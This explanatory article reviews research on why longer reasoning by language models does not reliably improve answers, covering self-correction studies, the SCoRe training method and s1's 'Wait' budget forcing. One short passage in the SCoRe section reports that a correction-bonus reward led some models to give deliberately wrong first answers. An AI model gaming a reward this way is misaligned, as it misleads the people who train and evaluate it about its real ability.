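# Why longer thinking does not guarantee better answers from a language model, and how training can make extra steps useful

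## What it means for a model to think longer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it once, and people then ask it many questions. Test-time compute is the computation the model uses to answer those questions, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which learn during training to write out long workings before they answer. People call this "thinking", and there are several ways to make a model do it for longer.

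Longer thinking often gives better answers, but not reliably. A model may use the extra steps to repeat a mistake, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. It may also stop with most of its budget (the most tokens, steps or time it may use on one task) unused. There is evidence that training that rewards right results causes some of these failures, though many researchers expect it to fix them. The argument depends on what the extra computation consists of, starting with how a model produces a single word.

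### Tokens and reasoning traces

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which gives a probability for every token it could write next. The program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 passes. The reasoning trace is the text a model writes this way while working on a problem, before its final answer.

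A language model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. A longer question adds parallel computation to a pass, but no more sequential steps. The model can carry an intermediate result into another pass only by writing a token and reading it back. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) likened each written token to a recurrent state, a memory passed from one step to the next. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that with T written steps, a fixed-depth transformer, the design behind most current language models, can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only problems that can be split into work done in parallel.

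*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit on a puzzle in which each step needs the result of the one before. The input is a list of rotations, and the answer is which of 60 orientations an object ends up in. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the experimenters replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5% to 1.9%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote no steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Writing down only every second or every fourth result did not help.

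The same holds, less neatly, for full-sized models. When He and colleagues erased the traces of four open reasoning models and forced an immediate answer, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Accuracy on these problems therefore depends heavily on the trace, but a model does not necessarily use its trace well. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four, solved 62% of the rotation puzzles with four rotations but at most 7.5% of those with more than eight, even with its full trace.

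### Chain-of-thought prompting

Models were being prompted to write out their steps before most of this theory existed. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before each question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. But small models wrote fluent, illogical steps and did worse than without them, and the method helped little or not at all on problems that needed only one step.

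Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the extra tokens alone. They had models replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did about as well as they did with no reasoning. Newer models benefit a little more from empty tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition problems. It scored 45% when it had to answer immediately, 51% when a count from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer, and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning. Length alone therefore helps a little, but most of the benefit depends on what the tokens contain.

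### One long attempt or several separate ones

In sequential scaling, the model continues a single attempt for longer, so that later steps build on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, the model makes several attempts from scratch and a rule picks one answer. The simplest rule is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Other rules use a second model to score the answers, or a mechanical check such as running a program against tests.

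Separate attempts are usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. It counts a problem as solved even if nobody could have identified the right attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that on competition problems, pass@k for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When majority voting or a scoring model had to choose the answer, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A theorem in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) explains the plateau for voting. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the wrong one.

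Whether one long trace works better than several short ones depends on the task. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, found problems about whether points in a network are connected where matching one long trace takes exponentially many short ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested tasks that consist of carrying out many steps in order, voting over short answers helped far less than written reasoning with the same total number of tokens. But in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), several traces sharing 16,000 tokens gave about 22% more accuracy than extending a single trace to that length. These results suggest that fresh starts cannot replace a long computation in which each step depends on the one before, but work well on problems with a fairly short solution that the model finds only some of the time.

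### The o1 curve

Longer thinking had been a prompting technique, but in September 2024 it became a selling point for o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with a chart of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily with test-time compute, which the chart plots on a logarithmic scale. Each equal step along that scale multiplies the compute by the same factor, so ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* described the pattern as exponentially more compute for linear gains. If each doubling adds five points, a gain of fifty points requires ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original compute.

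Accuracy rose further when o1 made separate attempts at each problem. On the 2024 exams, it averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 12%. The chart plots only average accuracy on one exam with short, checkable answers, for a model whose training was meant to make long traces useful. It nonetheless did much to establish the broader idea that a model improves as long as it keeps thinking.

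### How models learn to write long traces

There are two main kinds of training for this. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce, token by token, finished traces written by people or a stronger model. When the traces come from another model, the method is called distillation. The model picks up the style of the traces, including their length and where they end. Because the training set normally contains only successful traces, the model gets no practice recovering from its own failures.

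In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts. With an outcome reward, a program compares the final answer with the known correct one and doesn't check the steps before it. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and pointless detours in a successful attempt also become more likely. Developers usually combine RL with imitation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard order, imitation first and then RL, to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

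OpenAI credited RL with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails. On that account, a long trace is a series of attempts with checks in between, and we can work out how much such a series helps.

### Five attempts at one problem

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) base a training recipe on a very simple model of such a series, which they call the p^k model. A language model makes up to k attempts at a problem, and each attempt independently fails with probability p. The language model recognises a right answer as soon as it has written one, and stops there. It fails only if all k attempts fail, which has probability p^k, so it succeeds with probability 1 − p^k. If p = 0.8 and k = 5, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. All five attempts fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the chance of success within five attempts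 is about 67%.

If the model cannot recognise a right answer, it has no grounds for choosing among its five answers, and whichever it submits has a 20% chance of being right. If it can recognise one but every attempt repeats the first, the chance is again 20%, for five times the compute. For extra steps to help, later attempts must differ from earlier ones, the model must be able to tell better answers from worse ones, and it must stop at the right time. The p^k model assumes all three conditions, but real attempts are not independent and real checks make errors.

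Separate attempts come closest to being independent. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Average success over a whole test rises more slowly because p varies from problem to problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts, but it actually solves 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the set, and ten attempts at those are little more likely to succeed than one.

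Within a single trace, it is much less reasonable to assume that attempts are independent, because the model reads its earlier attempts as it writes the next. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested models that revised, summarised or merged their own previous answers over many rounds, in 27 combinations of method, model and test. Within the first four rounds, 53.8% of the runs entered a small set of answers that they were then unlikely to leave. This does no harm when the set contains the right answer. But by the paper's most cautious estimate, about one in thirteen of these sets lacked the right answer to a question that the same model, using the same method, got right in another run.

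Checkers vary in how well they tell better answers from worse ones, and a small error rate lowers the chance of a right answer more than one might expect. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. Iyengar derives the chance of ending with a right answer with k attempts as (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that any attempt passes. Here a is 0.20 and s is 0.28. The table compares this checker with a perfect one and with no checker, using p = 0.8 and independent attempts throughout.

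| Attempts (k) | Perfect checker | Checker that passes one wrong answer in ten | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 20% |

The middle column never exceeds 71%, however large k is, because 71% of the answers that pass the checker are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in programming, where the checker was a limited set of tests. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed the tests, and some of these models could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts of their own. When faulty programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

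A good method for selecting among a model's answers can greatly improve its results. OpenAI tested a model derived from o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points using tests and a scoring function to choose submissions, whereas random choice would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's judging system could check the answers instead.

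A model can stop too early or too late. If it stops after two of its five attempts, it succeeds 36% of the time instead of 67%. He and colleagues found a similar loss in real traces. When they cut Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME problems to the first quarter, half or three quarters, accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%, respectively. A model that stops as soon as it has a right answer needs on average only 3.4 of the five attempts. If it continues and submits its last answer, its success rate falls back to 20%, even on problems it had already solved.

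## Asking a model to check its own answer

The p^k model assumes that a language model recognises a right answer once it has written one. A direct way to test this is to ask a model, without new information, to review its answer and change it if it is wrong. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. By 2023 several well-known papers had reported that it raised accuracy.

### The 2023 experiments

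In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the method on tests where those papers had found gains. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and the open model Llama-2. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 word problems in the GSM8K test set and 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. To save money, the researchers gave the other models 200 questions from each.

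In each round of review, the model received two requests. The first was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The second was to answer again in light of the problems it had found. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 received a more neutral request, worded to allow that the answer could be correct or incorrect. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, a program compared each answer with the known solution and ended the review as soon as the answer was right.

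| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopped by correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
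| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the labels, every model did worse after review. On 200 questions, a two-point loss is only four answers, so the GPT-4-Turbo results show little more than that review did not help. GPT-3.5's fall from 75.8% to 38.1% is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look somewhat relevant, combined with a request that pushes the model towards choosing a different option. None of the three wordings of the request they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 produced a gain.

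Review helped GPT-3.5 fix a wrong answer to one of the word problems but led it to abandon a correct answer to another. In the first, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-3.5 counted the absences twice, first subtracting four guests and then multiplying by 0.75, and got $18. On review it changed this to the correct $24. In the second, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5, so he spends $75 over 30 days. GPT-3.5 got this right, but when asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake and changed the answer.

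### Why earlier studies had found gains

Some of the earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A model that stops at its first right answer never replaces it with a wrong one, so its accuracy cannot fall. But someone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model to find them. On a multiple-choice question, the request to try again also reveals that the last choice was wrong.

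Another study used an unclear first instruction. The task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the instructions did not make clear that every concept was required until the review step. After review, coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and review lowered this to 75.1%.

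A third group of studies compared methods that used different amounts of computation. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

### The arithmetic of revision

*Confidence v.s. Critique*, a 2024 paper, split self-correction into two abilities, keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy before review, c the share of right answers that the review spoils, and w the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The new accuracy is

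a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then checks every answer. If it changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 10% of its wrong answers, it loses 4 right answers and gains 2, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Accuracy falls even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

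To break even, w must equal c multiplied by a/(1 − a). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this multiplier rises steeply, from 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. The paper also applies the formula to GPT-4's first round of review on GSM8K, where the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Only 9 answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 repaired at most 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. It therefore lost accuracy despite keeping at least 91% of its right answers.

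More rounds do not solve the problem. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if c and w stay constant, accuracy converges to w/(c + w) wherever it starts. In the example above, this limit is 67%, so accuracy falls if it starts at 80% and rises if it starts at 50%. The measured accuracy of eight models over five rounds closely followed the predicted curves. With correct labels, c is zero and the limit becomes 100%, which is why the early studies looked promising.

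### Later models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often 29 open models repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones when reviewing their work. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its original answers were right, so it spoiled more answers than it repaired.

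The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Part of this gain may come from formatting, since Zhang scored unreadable answers as wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that a second pass can merely put an answer into a form that the grading program can read, and that this effect alone can turn an apparent loss into a gain or the reverse. The wording of the review instruction also matters. Zhang compared five instructions on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on BoolQ. The neutral one lowered it least, and under stronger pressure to switch, models changed more additional right answers to wrong ones than they corrected.

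Review works much better when answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on SAT puzzles, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one is simple. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. But on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy slipped from 35.0% to 34.5%.

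The 2023 result therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Most of the newer models gained on most of these tests, though the strongest gained little on BBEH, possibly because the mistakes that better models still make are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. Errors in setting up a problem are harder to find by rechecking than calculation slips are.

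### Why imitating corrections failed

Training might improve both rates. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried training by imitation. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from the MATH collection twice, with an instruction to correct any error before the second attempt. One training set, built with the STaR method, kept only the traces in which a wrong answer became right. A second set paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They then made a version of each set that also included pairs of right answers, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

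The table shows the results on 500 MATH problems, along with those of SCoRe, the RL method Kumar and colleagues developed next. The last two columns show c and w, calculated from the published counts.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| STaR with right pairs added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
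| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Paired answers with right pairs added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

Imitation failed in two ways. One was collapse, in which the model learned to write a good first answer and then change little or nothing. In the extreme case, its revisions never made a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct.

The other problem was that the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but a model makes different mistakes after training. As training on paired answers went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first answers and worse at correcting its own.

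### How SCoRe works

RL removes the mismatch because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but RL alone does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only a right second answer, the model soon stopped changing its answers. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems by giving its best answer first and repeating it, or by revising its first answer into a better second one, but only revising teaches it to correct mistakes on new problems.

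SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can increase its reward only by improving on its first answer. In the second stage, each answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers before the bonus and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 10, the total reward is 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers, and −9 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

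This reward could also encourage a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, saw models do this while developing a related method. SCoRe's own results show little sign of it. First-answer accuracy rose 7.4 points on MATH and fell 1.3 points on the programming test HumanEval.

### What SCoRe gained

On MATH, review raised SCoRe's accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas it lowered the original model's by 11.2. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these two changes. Most of it comes from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. If SCoRe had improved only at fixing wrong answers, review would have cut its accuracy from 60.0% to 47.8%. If it had improved only at keeping correct answers, review would have raised its accuracy to 62.5%.

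On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% on its first answer to 64.6% on its second. Before training, it improved from 53.7% to 56.7%. The mismatch also appears in the coding results. A model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, compared with 60.6% for SCoRe, but when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

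Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Final accuracy on MATH fell from 64.4% to 61.4% without the first stage, to 62.6% without the bonus, and to 58.4% when STaR replaced RL in the second stage. A model trained with ordinary RL on single answers scored 61.8% on its first answers and 59.4% after reviewing them. Its first answers were only 2.6 points less accurate than SCoRe's final answers, and they required generating one answer per problem instead of two.

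SCoRe looks better when it is compared with repeated sampling at the same number of answers. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote among fresh attempts gained 7.4 points, while 16 attempts, each followed by one correction, gained 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds may help less.

In *PAG*, a 2025 paper, plain RL over two answers collapsed in the same way, and SCoRe only partly prevented it. Results were better when the model could revise its first answer only after judging it wrong. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that SCoRe-style training can break down on small models unless they first learn to make corrections.

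Abbasloo and Cheng trained two newer open models with SCoRe, which teaches a model to review its own work, and both gave better first answers afterward. They then had other models argue against each answer. When given a wrong argument against a correct answer, Qwen3-8B kept its answer 53% of the time before SCoRe training and 50% after it, so the training had not taught it to judge objections.

A different training method had the model argue against its own answer and rewarded it for judging the argument correctly. This raised the figure to 89%, but the model also accepted valid objections only 58% of the time, down from 84%.

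### Checks inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models check their work without being asked, so a separate review may add little. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied how much these built-in checks help by comparing reasoning models with instruct models, which learn to follow instructions but not to write long traces. They used GPT-4o to label faults, such as an invalid inference or a skipped step, in 15,282 traces from 15 open models, most of them in matched pairs. Among traces with at least one such fault, the recovery rate is the share that still end in the right answer.

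| Test | Reasoning models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (puzzles in pictures) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with pictures) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the first three tests, reasoning models recovered at two to three times the rate of instruct models. On MathVista and MMMU the rates were about equal, and reasoning models did better overall because they made fewer mistakes. On LogiQA2 the instruct models recovered more often and scored higher, 58.4% against 54.1%. The instruct models took more shortcuts on that test, which usually worked.

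The recovery rate probably overstates how often models correct themselves, because the list of faults includes lucky guesses. These are right answers reached by wrong reasoning, so they count as recoveries by definition. Better evidence comes from eight traces on each of 250 MATH-500 problems. On the same problem, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was right 27 percentage points more often in traces where it corrected itself than in traces where it didn't. For the instruct version, the difference was 8 points. These results are still correlational, and the models in the main comparison were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

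A model can pick up the habit of self-correction without RL. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had gone through only imitation training so far. The one trained on long traces corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses, and the other did so in 1.0%.

Checks that come after a complete answer achieve much less. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found every point where eight reasoning models reached a possible answer to a mathematics problem and kept thinking. The models began these checks on their own. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

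These findings are compatible with the higher recovery rates, because Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a model's first answer, and a model can correct a faulty step before then.

They also tested what models learn from traces that contain many checks. They cut successful traces off after an answer had appeared once, twice, and so on up to six times, then trained two models on the same number of tokens from each set. Training on the longest traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3.

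## Adding the word "Wait" when a model tries to finish

Reasoning models gain little from the checks they start on their own after reaching an answer. In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues published *s1*, which introduced a widely copied method for making a model keep checking when it was about to stop. They were looking for the simplest way to reproduce o1's rise in accuracy with longer thinking, and they used no RL.

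The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate these traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%.

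Only 53.6% of the traces ended in a right answer. Yang (2026), an s1 co-author, concludes in the dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* that the traces taught the model a pattern of reasoning, and that the underlying ability came from its original training on ordinary text.

### How budget forcing works

The s1 model writes its trace, then a marker that ends the thinking, then its answer. Budget forcing controls when that marker appears:

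1. Before the model starts, the user sets a maximum length for the trace, a number of forced continuations, or both.
2. If the trace reaches the maximum, the program inserts the end marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". The model must then answer from what it has written so far.
3. If the model produces the end marker while forced continuations remain, the program deletes the marker and adds "Wait" to the trace.
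4. The model reads the whole trace, now ending in "Wait", and continues from there. When it next tries to stop, the program either repeats step 3 or lets it answer.

The program adds "Wait" without checking whether the current answer is right. It relies on a pattern in traces like these, where "Wait" often comes just before a correction. In one example, s1 counted the letter r in "raspberry", got two and tried to stop. After the program added "Wait", s1 reread the question, counted again and got three.

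### Two more problems out of thirty

The table shows accuracy in per cent for s1 and for s1.1, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same 1,000 questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Times "Wait" added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 | 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
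| s1 | 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1 | 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| s1.1 | 0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1 | 1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 62.6 |
| s1.1 | 2 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |

In the best-known result, adding "Wait" raised s1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the exam's 30 problems. Accuracy had flattened by the sixth forced continuation. The stronger s1.1 model gained nothing on either exam.

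A gain of two problems is weak evidence, because Muennighoff and colleagues also report that scores can change significantly between runs with identical settings. A tiny numerical difference can change one token thousands of tokens into a trace, which then changes the rest of the trace. The evidence for choosing "Wait" over other words is equally weak. With two forced continuations, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 with "Wait", one problem more than the 50.0% it scored with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word.

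The forced continuations were also short. Without forcing, s1 averaged 6,984 thinking tokens per AIME problem in one run, and the highest point on its published curve is at 7,320 tokens. Most of the curve therefore covers lengths before the model would have stopped on its own.

### A rising curve from cutting a model short

Suppose a model normally finishes at 8,000 tokens and gets 50 of 100 problems right. If it has to answer after 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens instead, it gets 14, 26 or 38 right. Each doubling of the limit adds 12 correct answers, so the points lie on a straight line when the token limit is on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line to 16,000 tokens would give 62 correct answers.

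The experiment doesn't support that last number. The points below 8,000 show how much the model loses when it has to answer too soon. Past 8,000, its score might stay at 50 because it repeats its answers, fall because it abandons some right ones, or rise because it finds new solutions, and the four points don't show which would happen.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, July 2025) argued that s1's curve is largely of this kind. Wu tested four models on AIME 2024 under a series of length limits, the highest of which each model rarely exceeded. Accuracy rose with the limit for all four, including two Qwen models that had not been trained on long traces. Those two began to lose right answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below the length they needed. s1 could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its usual text, because its long traces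 contain a lot of repetition.

The s1 paper measures scaling as the average slope between every pair of points on the curve. This average gives the same weight to points that come from cutting the model's thinking short as to points that come from extending it, so it does not separate the two effects.

Whether accuracy rises or falls with length depends on how length is controlled. When Muennighoff and colleagues let s1 stop by itself and resampled until a trace fit under a limit, accuracy fell as the limit rose. Their explanation is that short traces tend to be ones where the model started on the right approach, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. They also trained a version on traces cut off at 4,096 tokens, so few of its training examples included the end of a trace. It wrote 20,721 tokens per AIME problem, about three times as many as s1, and scored 30%.

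### What repeated "Wait" does

Wu examined what s1 does past its natural stopping point when "Wait" is added up to seven times. Accuracy rose at the fourth addition and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answers to the same problems. Its answers changed even when total accuracy looked steady. For example, after one "Wait", s1 solved the first of two problems but not the second, and after another "Wait", it solved the second but not the first.

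Wu illustrates the pattern with a model choosing the larger of 9.11 and 9.8. It first chooses 9.11, which is wrong. After one "Wait" it switches to 9.8, and after another it returns to 9.11. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the three to keep.

Most answers did not change. The table gives average percentages over two or three runs on AIME 2024. The last two columns show how often the second "Wait" produced the same answer as the first, and how often it produced identical text.

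| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Same answer | Same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 98.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 87.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 82.0 | 1.1 |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 55.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it was re-checking its work and then copied its previous solution word for word. The three small gains don't mean much on 30 problems. Wu also added "Wait" to these four models' finished responses and sent the whole conversation back, which is closer to asking for a review than to interrupting a model's reasoning.

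### The proposed remedies

Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that gains flatten out and that suppressing the end marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The context window, the most text a model can read at once, also limits how long its reasoning can be. They suggested rotating between different words, penalising repeated tokens, raising the temperature (a setting that makes the choice of each token more random), and applying the method to a model trained with RL.

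Wu tried two of these. Raising the temperature to about 2 nearly eliminated word-for-word repetition in three of the four models but damaged their reasoning. Accuracy on first answers fell from 13.3% to 0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 28.3% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3. Even then, DeepSeek-V3 kept the same answer after the second "Wait" 80% of the time. A penalty on repeated tokens did little, because the models were repeating entire responses.

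In a test in the appendix of *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) forced models to continue two, four, six or eight times, alternating between "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait". Each continuation could add up to 2,048 tokens.

They first compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first had no further training. The second had trained on its own successful traces, using the STaR method, and its accuracy fell with each increase in the number of continuations. The third had trained on traces selected for making progress along the way as well as for succeeding. It did better than the other two with up to six continuations, then dipped at eight. The same phrases can therefore help one model and harm another that differs only in its training traces.

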